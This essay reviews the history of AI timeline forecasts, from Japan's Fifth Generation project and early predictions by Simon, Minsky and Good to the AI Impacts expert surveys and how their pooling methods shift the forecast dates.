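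Shapiro proposed that ICOT pay outside groups to write programs that those groups needed. Fifty grants of 10 million yen a year would have cost 500 million yen, about 7% of the project's 1991 budget. Japanese companies wanted this kind of software. Stanford University News Service reported in 1994 that one company, Sekisui, was saving about $8 million a year with an expert system, and Feigenbaum said that Japanese companies adopted the technology without much hesitation.

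In the United States, the Navy's help was a large part of why battle management worked. Its officers tested the software in a room near the Pacific Fleet's headquarters, using the same data the headquarters received. The Army, by contrast, saw no urgent need for a robotic vehicle and did not help fund its early development.

The pilot's assistant failed even though its customer was enthusiastic. The Air Force largely ran the project, and the contractors paid half the development costs in the hope of winning later orders. The software still could not recognize certain manoeuvres or predict where the aircraft would be after them. An early market test could have directed ICOT toward more useful programs and might have exposed the limits of its approach sooner, but customers could not have supplied the scientific advances the programs needed.

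### Funding and prestige

Japan's planners had political reasons to be ambitious. According to Shapiro's 1982 report, the project's goals included raising Japan's prestige and refuting the accusation that the country only exploited knowledge from abroad. In 1984, Creative Computing quoted Japanese statements that the project would also provide "bargaining power" and fulfil the country's duty as an economic power. MITI also had to negotiate the project's budget with the Ministry of Finance every year.

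These motives help explain why MITI accepted such a grand vision, but they aren't evidence that anyone moved a date or inflated a target because of them. The evidence from Strategic Computing is more direct, because Cooper wanted dates to win funding and Kelly raised the researchers' numbers. Even there, politics affected some goals more than others. Speech recognition was in the same sales document as the land vehicle, and its researchers kept to their schedule.

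### Was the project a failure?

Garvey disputes the usual verdict that the project failed. A 2019 article by Garvey in the *Pacific Historical Review* describes the project as open to foreigners, free of military influence and corporate profit motives, and without plans for commercial products. American experts presented it as an economic threat anyway, and people later remembered it as a failure. Garvey's 2018 essay adds that nobody judged Strategic Computing, MCC, Alvey or ESPRIT by the same standard. One person at a Strategic Computing conference said that programme was already a success because "We've got the money."

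Tokyo College, a research institute at the University of Tokyo, also suggests that American visitors looked for the concerns of American AI research and missed that the Japanese had different aims. Bibel, one of the technical evaluators, praised ICOT in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project* (1992) for showing that logic could serve as a single framework for designing both machines and software. The project also trained hundreds, perhaps thousands, of engineers.

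Garvey is right about the double standard, and it is unfair to fault ICOT for failing to dominate a market it never tried to enter. But the planners did make predictions about use. Haridi and Sundström, in *Some Reflections on the Fifth Generation Project*, understood the goals to include tools for advanced applications that would be increasingly in demand during the 1990s. JIPDEC had also described computers that could converse and learn. The project's research was productive but its forecast was bad, and its defenders mostly defend the research.

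### The same causes today

AI development today focuses on large neural networks, which differ most from the Fifth Generation's machines in how they get their knowledge. They learn from text, images and practice, so nobody has to write the rules. Gwern notes that one type of network handles the problems that defeated DARPA's vehicle well, such as shadows and patched roads, and that networks keep improving with more data and computing power. Faster hardware therefore does more than add a few steps of search. This removes the most important cause of the Fifth Generation's shortfall, although some researchers doubt that further scaling will supply every ability AGI needs.

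The hardware risk is also smaller. Developers train networks mostly on graphics processors, which have a large market of their own. Developers are also using more chips designed for neural networks, but they can move a model between makers' chips with some work. ICOT had no such alternative for most of its programs.

Today's systems have paying users, but that is weaker evidence that transformative AI is near than it may seem. Expert systems also had customers. In another passage that Gwern quotes, the US Department of Commerce put the world market for AI systems at about $900 million in 1994. Frederick Hayes-Roth, a leading expert-system researcher, thought the technology had a permanent place in industry, yet wrote in 1993 that it had "no hope" of producing robust, general, human-like intelligence. Revenue shows that a product is useful, but a useful product may not lead to AGI.

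Like today's AI developers, ICOT measured its progress regularly. Its measure, logical inferences per second, rose for ten years while the machines came no closer to understanding speech. Today's benchmarks are better because they test what a system can do, but they can still mislead if developers work toward the test. Martin Marietta, which built DARPA's vehicle, increasingly aimed for the specific abilities that its next demonstration required, at the expense of more general ones.

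Reliance on one approach may be a recurring weakness. Today's leading laboratories compete and often change their training methods, so they are more flexible than ICOT was. But nearly all of them use large neural networks, and a limit common to such networks would hold them back at the same time. Choosing the right approach does not guarantee the right date either. Treleaven noticed in 1992 that the plan for Japan's successor project, Real World Computing, was almost identical to the Fifth Generation plan, with neural networks substituted for logic. Neural networks did eventually succeed, but about twenty years later.

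Garvey calls the 1980s episode the first AI arms race and compares it to the current one between the United States and China. In the 2018 essay, Garvey thought the Chinese threat might have more substance than the Japanese one, since China had openly set a goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. Outsiders can also test the models that Chinese companies release, whereas in 1983 they had little more than a plan to react to. These tests show how close China is to the United States, but they don't measure either country's progress toward AGI. Competition can bring AGI sooner if it leads both countries to spend more on research, but a forecaster who already counts that spending should not move the date again because of the race.

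## Dates given by individual AI researchers since the 1950s

The committee that planned the Fifth Generation project met more than a hundred times before it settled on a ten-year schedule. Individual researchers usually reached their dates faster, by seeing a program do something new and judging how quickly the field was moving.

### The Georgetown-IBM translator

On 7 January 1954, a computer at IBM's headquarters in New York translated more than sixty Russian sentences into English. Léon Dostert, a Georgetown University linguist, had organized the demonstration with IBM. In IBM's press release, *701 Translator* (1954), he predicted that "five, perhaps three years hence", machine translation "in important functional areas of several languages may well be an accomplished fact".

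The computer had a dictionary of 250 words and six rules that used numbered tags on the dictionary entries. Russian puts the words for "major general" in the opposite order, *gyeneral mayor*. The entry for *gyeneral* had tag 21 and the entry for *mayor* had tag 110. Whenever the computer met tag 110, it looked back for tag 21 and, if it found it, printed the two words in reverse. Dostert guessed that scientific and technical writing in general might need as many as a hundred rules. That was about seventeen times as many as the team had just used, so finishing in a few years would have seemed reasonable.

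The estimate was far too low because the linguists had fitted the rules to their sample sentences. Hutchins (2004), in *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954*, notes that the sample had no negatives, questions, or sentences with more than one clause. The computer looked only at neighbouring words and never had more than two translations to choose from. Most of the sentences were about chemistry, and a bigger dictionary could have produced more like them. The journalists preferred the sentences on general topics, but the codes the linguists had written for these were of little use for other sentences. In 1956 Georgetown received money for a full-scale project, whose researchers examined the 1954 coding for a few months and then dropped it.

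The Edinburgh AI researcher Donald Michie later illustrated the difficulty with an example from a colleague's work. In *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (Michie, 1973), city councilmen refuse some women a permit for a demonstration because "they" feared violence. Here "they" means the councilmen, but if the sentence ends with "advocated revolution" instead, it means the women. A translator into French has to know which, because the pronouns differ, and no rule about neighbouring words can settle it. The translator has to know how councilmen and protesters tend to behave.

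In 1966 an American advisory committee found that no machine had translated general scientific text and that none was about to. The government then cancelled its funding for such projects. Machines now translate ordinary prose between many languages, so Dostert's forecast came true decades late, with systems that learn from text instead of following a linguist's rules.

Dostert hedged the forecast and compared the demonstration to the Wright brothers' first flight at Kitty Hawk, but later accounts dropped the hedge. According to the reference website History of Information, for example, participants claimed that translation would be "a solved problem" in three to five years. Dostert also had a reason to sound hopeful, since Hutchins thinks the demonstration was probably meant more to attract research money than to show what the method could do.

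### Simon and Newell's ten-year predictions

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, made four predictions in a talk that Simon gave in 1957 and that they published in 1958. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints much of the talk. After describing what computers could already do and how fast the research was moving, Simon said that the following would happen within ten years.

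| Prediction for 1967 | What Simon could point to in 1957 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A computer is world chess champion, unless the rules bar it | Several programs that knew the rudiments of chess | IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 |
| A computer discovers and proves an important new theorem | A program that found proofs of theorems | 1996 at the earliest |
| A computer writes music that critics accept as having considerable aesthetic value | A computer in Illinois that composed counterpoint | Hard to date, because Simon did not say which critics or how many |
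| Most theories in psychology take the form of computer programs, or of qualitative statements about them | The theorem program, which researchers also used to predict how people solve problems | Has not happened |

It is also hard to say when the theorem prediction came true. In 1996 a program proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra question that had been open for about sixty years, but its importance is debatable. The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, is clearly important. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of it found with the company's AI, Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. Judged by that proof, the prediction came true 59 years late.

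Simon admitted in the talk that successful programs were "still very few". The extracts don't estimate how far knowing the rudiments of chess was from beating the world champion, so his ten-year forecast rested on his sense of the field's momentum. Some people who knew the game could see the gap. Chess Programming Wiki's *Herbert Simon* quotes someone who recalled reading about the chess program behind the forecast and laughing at it because "I knew too much about chess".

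Muehlhauser (2016), who reviewed early AI forecasts for Open Philanthropy, quotes a history by Feigenbaum and McCorduck that says the young scientists of the 1950s and 1960s believed that whoever understood great chess playing would understand the core of human thought. Deep Blue's win showed that this belief was wrong, as the forecast date had been. The machine relied on enormous computing speed and could not do anything else.

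When asked for a reference in 1998, Simon called the predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said that in an equivalent position he would make them again, for the same reasons (Rapaport and Simon, 1998, *citation needed for your prediction about chess*). That verdict is defensible only if the ten-year deadline is ignored. Computers did become chess champions and theorem provers, but anyone who had planned around the 1967 date would have been badly misled.

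Simon's most quoted forecast is that machines would be capable, within twenty years, "of doing any work that a man can do". Writers often date it to 1965, but Muehlhauser traces it to 1960 and notes that Simon went on to say people would keep the jobs in which machines had the smallest advantage, such as work in rough physical surroundings, some kinds of problem solving, and services that depend on meeting face to face. Muehlhauser therefore doubts that Simon meant anything like high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). This doubt is reasonable with respect to jobs and costs, since HLMI requires machines to be cheaper than people at everything. But Simon clearly claimed that machines would be technically able to do any human work within twenty years, and that was false whether the period ended in 1980 or 1985.

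### Good, Minsky and Lenat

I. J. Good, a British mathematician and cryptologist, was unusually open about his reasoning. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or about 13 to 30 years. He was assuming that someone would build one within a century, which he thought more likely than not. In 1962 he gave a single year, 1978, and argued that the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. After that, he argued, a machine with a baby's potential would cost many times as much but need no new idea, and one with the potential of the baby Newton would cost only a little more.

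In this argument, every step after the lizard is a matter of expense, so nearly all the scientific difficulty is in reaching the lizard, which nobody had done. By 1970 Good had moved his date to 1994, give or take ten years, which was sixteen years later than the date he had given eight years before.

Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at MIT, wrote in 1967 that within a generation "the problem of creating 'artificial intelligence' will be substantially solved". He based this on machines' ability to play games and learn to play them, handle abstract mathematical problems, and deal with some expressions in ordinary language. A generation has no exact length, but by the late 1990s one had passed by any reasonable definition, and AI still consisted of programs for particular jobs.

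A much bolder forecast, also attributed to Minsky, appeared in a 1970 *Life* magazine article by Brad Darrach, which quoted him as predicting "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, wrote a long rebuttal at the time, and later called the quotation "made up". Muehlhauser gives good reasons to believe the denial. A researcher who had spent a lot of time with Darrach said that many of the article's quotations were imaginary or out of context, and the article calls Alan Turing "Ronald". Minsky's memory of having been cautious is harder to check, because the earliest evidence Muehlhauser found for it dates from 1981.

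The denial has had little effect on the quotation's popularity. The entry in the Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), a website that collects failed forecasts, attributes the quotation to Minsky with a deadline of 1978 and does not mention the dispute.

By the mid-1970s most researchers had stopped naming dates for human-level AI. Muehlhauser reports that one search for individual forecasts published between 1971 and 1992 found three. The closest thing to the earlier optimism was Cyc, which Douglas Lenat began in 1984 at MCC, an American consortium formed in response to Japan's Fifth Generation project. Lenat's earlier programs had made some discoveries and then stalled, which he attributed to how little knowledge they contained. He therefore planned for Cyc's staff to write out common-sense knowledge by hand for about ten years, until the system had enough to learn the rest by reading.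 That had not happened by the mid-1990s, and people were still adding knowledge by hand long afterwards.

### Dreyfus's objection

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus criticized this reasoning early on in a report for the RAND Corporation, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965). He argued that the optimists combined early successes on simple tasks with a belief that intelligent activities differ only in complexity. That belief implies that a program that does something simple is a small version of one that does something hard, and that more effort will turn the first into the second. But if the belief is false, the simple program may have nothing to do with the hard one.

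Dreyfus thought it was false because people, unlike programs of the time, are dimly aware of things they aren't attending to, separate what is essential in a situation from what is incidental, and tolerate ambiguity. He sorted intelligent activity into four types and argued that two of them depend on these abilities. He thought real progress on those two would require "computers of an entirely different sort", and that the brain was the only existing example.

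Others call the mistake the first-step fallacy, a name that goes back to the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. Dreyfus later compared it to climbing a hill and expecting to reach the sky. The climber gains height with every step, at a rate that can be measured accurately, but can go no higher than the top of the hill.

The history of translation fits this well. Adding rules to the 1954 system did not lead to a good translator, and the researchers who eventually built one had started with a different approach. Muehlhauser expected Dreyfus's report to be weak, but judged it largely correct about the AI of the 1960s, and for roughly the right reasons.

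The report has held up less well as a forecast, though. Large neural networks running on digital chips do much of what Dreyfus thought beyond a digital computer, including reading ambiguous sentences. Muehlhauser points out that Dreyfus often wrote "digital computer" when he meant one programmed in the style of the day, and some of his claims hold up under that reading. His objection to extrapolating from a first success is sound, but it shows only that the remaining difficulty is unknown. Concluding from it that the goal is impossible or far off is also an unsupported forecast.

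### Doubts that turned out wrong

Dreyfus's doubts about particular tasks held up badly. Seymour Papert, an AI researcher at MIT, replied to him in a memo, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (Papert, 1968). With some sarcasm, Papert chose as Dreyfus's best argument the claim that a computer-controlled arm could not be expected to move fast enough to play ping-pong. Robot arms now play it against people. Papert also dismissed Dreyfus's explanation of why machines could play checkers but not chess. In 1967, Dreyfus had already lost a game of chess to a program written at MIT.

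After Deep Blue's victory, some people shifted their doubts to Go, which has far more possible positions than chess. The astrophysicist Piet Hut told The New York Times in 1997 that it might take a hundred years or longer for a computer to beat people at Go. DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in 2016. Hut's forecast was reasonable given the methods of 1997, because searching through moves, as Deep Blue did, was hopeless in Go. AlphaGo combined search with neural networks that had learned which positions were promising.

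Dostert and Hut made similar mistakes, although one date was too early and the other too late. Each judged the whole problem by the methods of his time. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had noticed this mistake in 1963, when he wrote that prophecies are usually too conservative because people extend a straight line while technology grows exponentially, and because nobody foresees the sudden changes. He suggested that a person in the railway age would predict faster trains and dismiss aeroplanes as too fanciful.

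### Armstrong and Sotala's 95 predictions

To avoid choosing cases that suit an argument, Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, used a database of 257 statements about the future of AI since 1950, collected by researchers at the Singularity Institute. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each forecast to a single year, taking the midpoint where the forecaster had given a range.

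Gaps of fifty years between forecasts were common. Armstrong and Sotala then tested two popular theories about forecasters. One holds that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, in time to save them from dying. They rejected that theory because, of the 55 predictions where they could estimate the forecaster's lifespan, only 12 fell within five years of the expected date of death.

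The other theory is that forecasters always put AI fifteen to twenty-five years away, which is soon enough for their work to matter but late enough to spare them embarrassment. Armstrong and Sotala found more support for this one. Of the 62 predictions they classed as expert, 21 put AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the other 33. The fifteen predictions in the database that had already failed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts were indistinguishable from non-experts and that expertise added nothing to a timeline.

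This last finding came from a spreadsheet error. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published database had no column for who was an expert. It did have a column for how each forecaster had reached the date, and one possible entry was "expert authority". That entry seems to have covered both experts who relied on intuition and non-experts who relied on experts. Exactly 62 predictions had it, the same number that Armstrong and Sotala had attributed to experts. An expert who gave an argument would therefore have been counted as a non-expert, while Darrach, the *Life* journalist, was counted as an expert. Five forecasters, including Good and Ray Kurzweil, appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction.

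Armstrong then regrouped the forecasts by the kind of person who had made them:

| Group | AI in 10 to 25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups differ, so the claim that experts and non-experts make similar forecasts is no longer supported. The difference doesn't show that experts forecast better, and the first row may only reflect that optimists tend to join the field.

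The preference for dates 10 to 25 years ahead still appears, but more weakly. Armstrong saw it in every group except "everyone else", though the data were very sparse. This is a bad sign, because forecasters following the evidence should have predicted shorter waits as the years went by, or longer ones when the work proved harder. If people writing in 1960 and in 2010 both say twenty years, the number probably reflects what feels comfortable to predict more than the state of AI.

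The database is also a poor sample of what researchers thought. Muehlhauser sorted 65 of its individual forecasts and found that 46 came from three groups: 5 from the first AI scientists, 18 from a close circle of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s, and 23 from one blogger's interviews in 2011 and 2012. People in the same circle share arguments, so 18 forecasts from one circle carry much less information than 18 independent ones.

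### Michie's poll of 1972

The best evidence of what ordinary researchers expected in the early years is a poll Michie published in his 1973 article. For the poll, 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence estimated how long it would take to build a computer with the intelligence of an adult human. According to Muehlhauser's figures, 27% said 20 years or less, 32% said between 20 and 50 years, and 42% said more than 50.

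AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* summarizes the same poll differently, saying that almost everyone expected it to take more than twenty years. The two summaries probably differ in how they count people who answered "20 years", since AI Impacts also describes the answers as roughly divided between 20 years, 50 years and more. On either count, a forecast like Simon's was a minority view among people who knew the field. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, noted that almost three quarters of the answers had not yet been proved wrong. The 50-year mark passed in 2022, so that is now true of only about 42%. The answers were still too optimistic, but much less so than the famous quotations.

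This comparison is limited because the poll came after fifteen years of disappointments, and the same people might have given nearer dates in 1957. But there were doubters then too. At a panel discussion in 1961, Minsky said he would bet that a computer of the day, properly programmed, could read printed letters faster than a person. John Pierce, who directed research at Bell Labs, answered, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?" Shannon, on the same panel, said that pattern recognition and translation might need a different type of computer. Most early publications in the field gave no date, so they don't appear in lists of failed predictions.

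Michie put little weight on the poll. He wrote that there was no objective basis for predicting the rate of progress and that one could only sample opinion.

### From an AI result to AGI today

Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a far greater achievement than anything Simon could point to in 1957, but it is not enough to establish that AGI will arrive within a year or two. In 2012, Armstrong and Sotala used the Riemann hypothesis to illustrate how hard it is to forecast progress that depends on insight. They distinguished insight from "grind", work that needs only time and money, and said that a date based on grind is worth believing only if the forecaster can show that no new ideas are needed. An AI that can prove such theorems weakens one reason for expecting AGI to be far off, because it may supply some of the missing ideas itself.

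But it does not show that the remaining problems resemble mathematics. In a 1957 talk, Simon distinguished well-structured problems, which have an exactly stated goal and a known way of computing the answer, from ill-structured ones, which may have a vague goal, such as deciding how good a school system is. He thought most of an executive's important decisions were ill-structured. Finding a proof is hard, but a computer can check every line of it, and a company can train a model on millions of checked attempts. Nobody can check a school policy that way. Anyone who infers from the proof that AGI is near is therefore assuming, as the chess enthusiasts did, that a machine with one admired ability will have the others.

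The better arguments for short timelines don't rely on that step. In 1957 Simon had a handful of separate programs, each written for one job, whereas today a single model writes software, translates, and proves theorems, and developers have watched the same general method improve over many successive models. That is much stronger evidence than a first success, and people who dismissed it have also made serious mistakes. Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI, reported that the progress of language models in 2022 and 2023 surprised most experts. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, the journalist Dylan Matthews admits he thought several acquaintances were making a bad bet when they built their careers around AI, and says the bet succeeded beyond anything he had imagined.

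Dreyfus's objection still applies to the progress that models have yet to make. To answer it, a forecaster needs evidence that models are improving at work with vague goals and slow feedback, such as running a project for a year, and that the rate of improvement fits the forecast date.

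## Surveys of AI researchers

Michie's 1972 poll had 67 respondents. Since 2012, researchers have surveyed hundreds and then thousands of AI specialists about when machines will match people, usually asking for probabilities as well as dates. These surveys don't depend on one person's optimism the way Simon's and Dostert's forecasts did. But the organizers combine many partial answers to calculate the date that newspapers report, and their choice of method can move that date by decades.

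### Who answers

Most of the surveys come from AI Impacts, a research project that Katja Grace leads. Its largest, in autumn 2023, is described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). It surveyed 2,778 people who had published in one of six leading AI conferences or journals in the previous year. Grace and her colleagues note that these people know the technology well but are not experts in forecasting.

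About 15% of the people invited took part. Most groups replied at similar rates, so the sample doesn't seem to lean toward one part of the field. Within each group, though, people with strong views about the future of AI may have been more willing to answer.

Each forecast date is based on answers from only some of the participants, because the organizers kept the survey short by asking each person only some of the questions. The question on high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) received 1,714 answers, the one on full automation of labour received 774, and those on 39 narrower tasks received about 250 each.

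### Two ways to ask

Half of the participants, chosen at random, estimated how many years it would take for HLMI to have a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of existing (the fixed-probabilities form). The other half estimated the chance that HLMI would exist within 10, 20 and 40 years (the fixed-years form).

The two forms produce very different answers. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the 2023 data and listed the raw replies. With fixed probabilities, the median respondent put the 50% point 20 years away, which is inside the 15-to-25-year range that individual forecasters have long favoured. With fixed years, the median respondent gave HLMI a 30% chance within 20 years and reached 50% at 40 years. The organizers assigned the forms at random, so the two groups should have held much the same opinions, and the wording alone moved the 50%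 point from 20 years to 40.

Grace and colleagues had seen the same effect in their earlier surveys. They don't know which form is more accurate, so they give both equal weight. The effect may arise because someone who has to name a year for a 90% chance must imagine the event happening, while someone who has to give a probability can enter zero. At least 15% of respondents given the fixed-years form entered zero for the first ten years.

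### Fitting a curve

Half of the participants gave years and half gave probabilities, so the organizers cannot average the raw answers. They first convert each person's three points into a curve showing that person's probability of HLMI by every future year. Grace and colleagues use a gamma distribution, whose cumulative curve starts at zero and rises toward 100%. Two parameters set its shape, so it can match two points exactly but usually not all three.

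Most of the gamma curves fit acceptably, but some have large errors. Adamczewski shows one respondent who gave an event a 90% chance within 150 years, but the curve fitted to their answers gives it 99.98%. When Adamczewski replaced the gamma curves with flexible ones that match all three points, the pooled result hardly changed.

### Pooling the curves

The choice of pooling method matters much more. Grace and colleagues take each year in turn and average everyone's probability for it. Another option is to take the median probability. Suppose three researchers gave these chances of HLMI:

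| | By 2040 | By 2080 |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher A | 2% | 20% |
| Researcher B | 10% | 95% |
| Researcher C | 90% | 100% |
| Mean | 34% | 72% |
| Median | 10% | 95% |

A single confident researcher raises the mean probability for early years, and a single sceptic lowers it for later ones. Adamczewski found this pattern in every question he checked. The mean therefore gives more weight both to HLMI arriving soon and to it taking centuries.

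Averaging respondents' answers in years does not work, because a few people give enormous numbers. The mean answer for a 50% chance of full automation was about 784,000 years, and the median was 70 years.

A third method averages the odds on a logarithmic scale, which gives more weight to extreme views. If one person says 1% and another says 10%, the ordinary mean is 5.5% and this method gives 3.2%. If the first person says 0.1% instead, the ordinary mean falls only to 5.05%, while this method gives 1.0%. The method doesn't work on the survey data because many respondents answered exactly 0% or 100%, and a single such answer would set the average to that value regardless of the other answers.

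Adamczewski's preferred version uses the median and also merges the HLMI question with the one about full automation, since the two describe nearly the same thing:

| Method | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI only, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Full automation only, mean | 2051 | 2116 | 2843 |
| Both questions, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The middle date moves from 2047 to 2073 even though no one's answer changes. Adamczewski is moderately confident that merging the questions is an improvement but has very low confidence that the median is better than the mean.

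However their forecasts are pooled, respondents disagree widely. A quarter of them put the chance of automation by 2048 below 1%, and another quarter put it above 60%. Many didn't realize how far apart they were. When Grace and colleagues asked 671 participants how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about HLMI, 44% said "not much" and only 10% said "a lot".

### The dates since 2012

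In 2012 and 2013, two philosophers at the University of Oxford ran the first modern survey, published as *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016). They polled four groups: people at a conference on the theory of AI, people at conferences on AGI, members of the Greek AI society, and the 100 most cited AI researchers. AI Impacts began its own series of surveys in 2016.

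| Survey | Respondents | Year with a 50% chance of HLMI |
|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 | 2040 |
| AI Impacts, 2016 | 352 | 2061 |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | 738 | 2060 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 |

The move from 2040 to 2061 does not mean that experts became more pessimistic, because the surveys differed. Müller and Bostrom used a weaker definition of HLMI, which covers only most professions. They asked only for the year by which HLMI would reach a given probability, a form of question that yields earlier dates. AGI enthusiasts, who gave the earliest dates, were the largest of their four groups of respondents.

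The AI Impacts surveys are easier to compare. According to *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (AI Impacts, 2022), almost all of that year's questions were identical to those of 2016, and both surveys went to authors at the same two conferences. Another team ran a follow-up in 2019 but changed the definition of HLMI, so its forecast dates aren't comparable with those from the AI Impacts surveys.

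AI Impacts ran a fourth survey in December 2024, with 1,580 respondents, and published it under a title that ends "sooner than we thought".

### The 13-year jump

The forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, although GPT-3 and the first programs that could write useful code appeared in that period. It then moved by 13 years in about 14 months.

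A change in the sample could have caused the jump, but Grace and colleagues found that surveying authors at six venues in 2023, instead of two, had no notable effect on opinion. Background does affect the answers, as respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the others. The question forms don't explain the jump either, since both surveys gave them equal weight. Even the fixed-years answers of 2023 put HLMI 34 years away, nearer than the combined 2022 figure of 37 years.

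Events between the surveys are the likelier cause. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 the following March, Google and Anthropic released rivals, and two widely publicized open letters warned about the risks of AI. Researchers saw one system handle a broad range of requests, and many changed their minds.

It is harder to know what respondents changed their minds about. Their forecasts for the 32 narrower tasks in both surveys moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 of them moved later. Most of those tasks were already expected within ten years, so their dates had little room to move earlier. Still, the answers don't identify any obstacle that respondents thought had gone away. The date for full automation moved 48 years earlier, from 2164 to 2116. People who revise a date by that much after a year did not hold the old date very firmly, and may not hold the new one firmly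 either.

### Tasks and occupations

The main difference between HLMI and full automation is that HLMI refers to every task and full automation to every occupation. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people would also be able to do every occupation, or very nearly. Yet in all three surveys the forecast date for full automation was more than sixty years after the one for HLMI. In 2023 the gap was 69 years, from 2047 to 2116.

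Grace and colleagues don't know why the questions about HLMI and full automation got different answers, but they list some differences between the questions. Only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question on full automation, participants had to estimate when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and then name a job likely to be among the last to go. Thinking about particular jobs may remind people of difficulties they overlook when asked about "every task".

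Some people may also have misread the question as being about when companies would actually replace their workers. The survey's wording rules out that reading, but even Sarma and colleagues describe the full-automation estimate as requiring economic deployment.

Readers mostly see the earlier date. Adamczewski checked 20 articles that cited the 2023 results and found seven that gave a date for HLMI or full automation. Six gave only the HLMI date, one gave both, and none gave only the full automation date. The common claim that AI researchers expect human-level AI by 2047 is accurate, but it leaves out their later answer to almost the same question.

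### Milestones that have come due

Nobody can score the HLMI forecasts yet, but the surveys also cover narrower tasks, and some of those forecasts have come due. The table gives a selection, with the year by which respondents gave each task a 50% chance of being achieved. The 2016 forecasts come from the paper on that survey, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*

| Task | Survey | Forecast | What happened |
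|---|---|---|---|
| Beat the best people at new levels of the game Angry Birds | 2016 | 2019 | Late: people still beat the best programs that year |
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker | 2016 | 2020 | About on time: the program Pluribus beat leading professionals in 2019 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | 2016 | 2022 | Late: a leading research robot folded 30 to 40 garments an hour in 2022 |
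| Beat the best StarCraft II players half the time, using video of the screen | 2016 | 2022 | Late: DeepMind's AlphaStar outranked 99.8% of players in 2019, but did not use video |
| Write simple algorithms in Python | 2016 | 2024 | Early: OpenAI's Codex, 2021 |
| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | 2016 | 2025 | Early: DeepMind's Agent57, 2020 |
| Write a history essay that would get a high grade at school | 2016 | 2026 | Early: GPT-4, 2023 |
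| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a mathematics contest for undergraduates | 2016 | 2050 | Early: in 2025 a DeepSeek model scored 118 out of 120 on the previous year's paper |
| Prove theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal | 2023 | 2045 | Early: 2026 at the latest |
| Solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics | 2023 | 2050 | Early: 2026 |

Researchers forecast that AI would be able to do four of these tasks by 2022, but only poker was achieved on time. A perfectly calibrated group would expect about two of the four, so this record is only slightly optimistic. The forecasts for writing and programming were a few years too late, and the forecast for mathematics was about 25 years too late.

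The entries for tasks that arrived later than forecast are less certain than those for tasks that arrived earlier. The surveys count a task as feasible if one of the best-funded laboratories could do it within a year of deciding to, even if none tries. A demonstration before the forecast date therefore proves that the forecast was too late, but the lack of one doesn't prove that a forecast was too early. Perhaps a large laboratory could have mastered Angry Birds by 2019 and saw no reason to try. That explanation is weak for laundry, since a robot that folded clothes as fast as a shop worker would have had customers.

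### The open mathematics problem

The largest error was in the 2024 survey, which predicted that a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems would be solved in about 2054, a date Todd cites. Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems, in November 2026, about two years after the survey instead of the expected 30. OpenAI had announced a solution to another, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, that September.

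By a rough calculation, this forecast did much worse than a coin flip. If the yearly chance of success is constant and the cumulative chance reaches 50% after 30 years, the chance of success within the first two years is 1 − 0.5^(2/30), or about 4.5%. That gives a Brier score of about 0.91, compared with 0.25 for a 50% forecast. Respondents didn't all assume a constant yearly chance, so their score could be somewhat better or worse.

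Bad luck is a poor explanation for this miss, though events with a 4.5% chance do happen. AI had also solved hundreds of other open problems by October 2026, according to Todd, and it had reached the Putnam and journal-theorem milestones decades earlier than forecast. These successes have common causes, so they aren't independent surprises, but together they show that researchers misjudged AI's progress across mathematics.

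They also did not correct the mistake over time. The 2023 respondents had forecast a solution to the open problem in 2050. Unless the two figures come from different pooling methods, the forecast moved four years later between 2023 and 2024, even though models were getting better at mathematics.

Todd, who also underestimated progress in mathematics, had assumed a larger gap between hard problems with known answers and problems that need a new idea. Armstrong and Sotala made a similar distinction between problems that need insight and problems that need only sustained work. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was among the few who expected the progress. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI forecasts, called Schmidt's prediction "pure fantasy".

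### The AAAI survey

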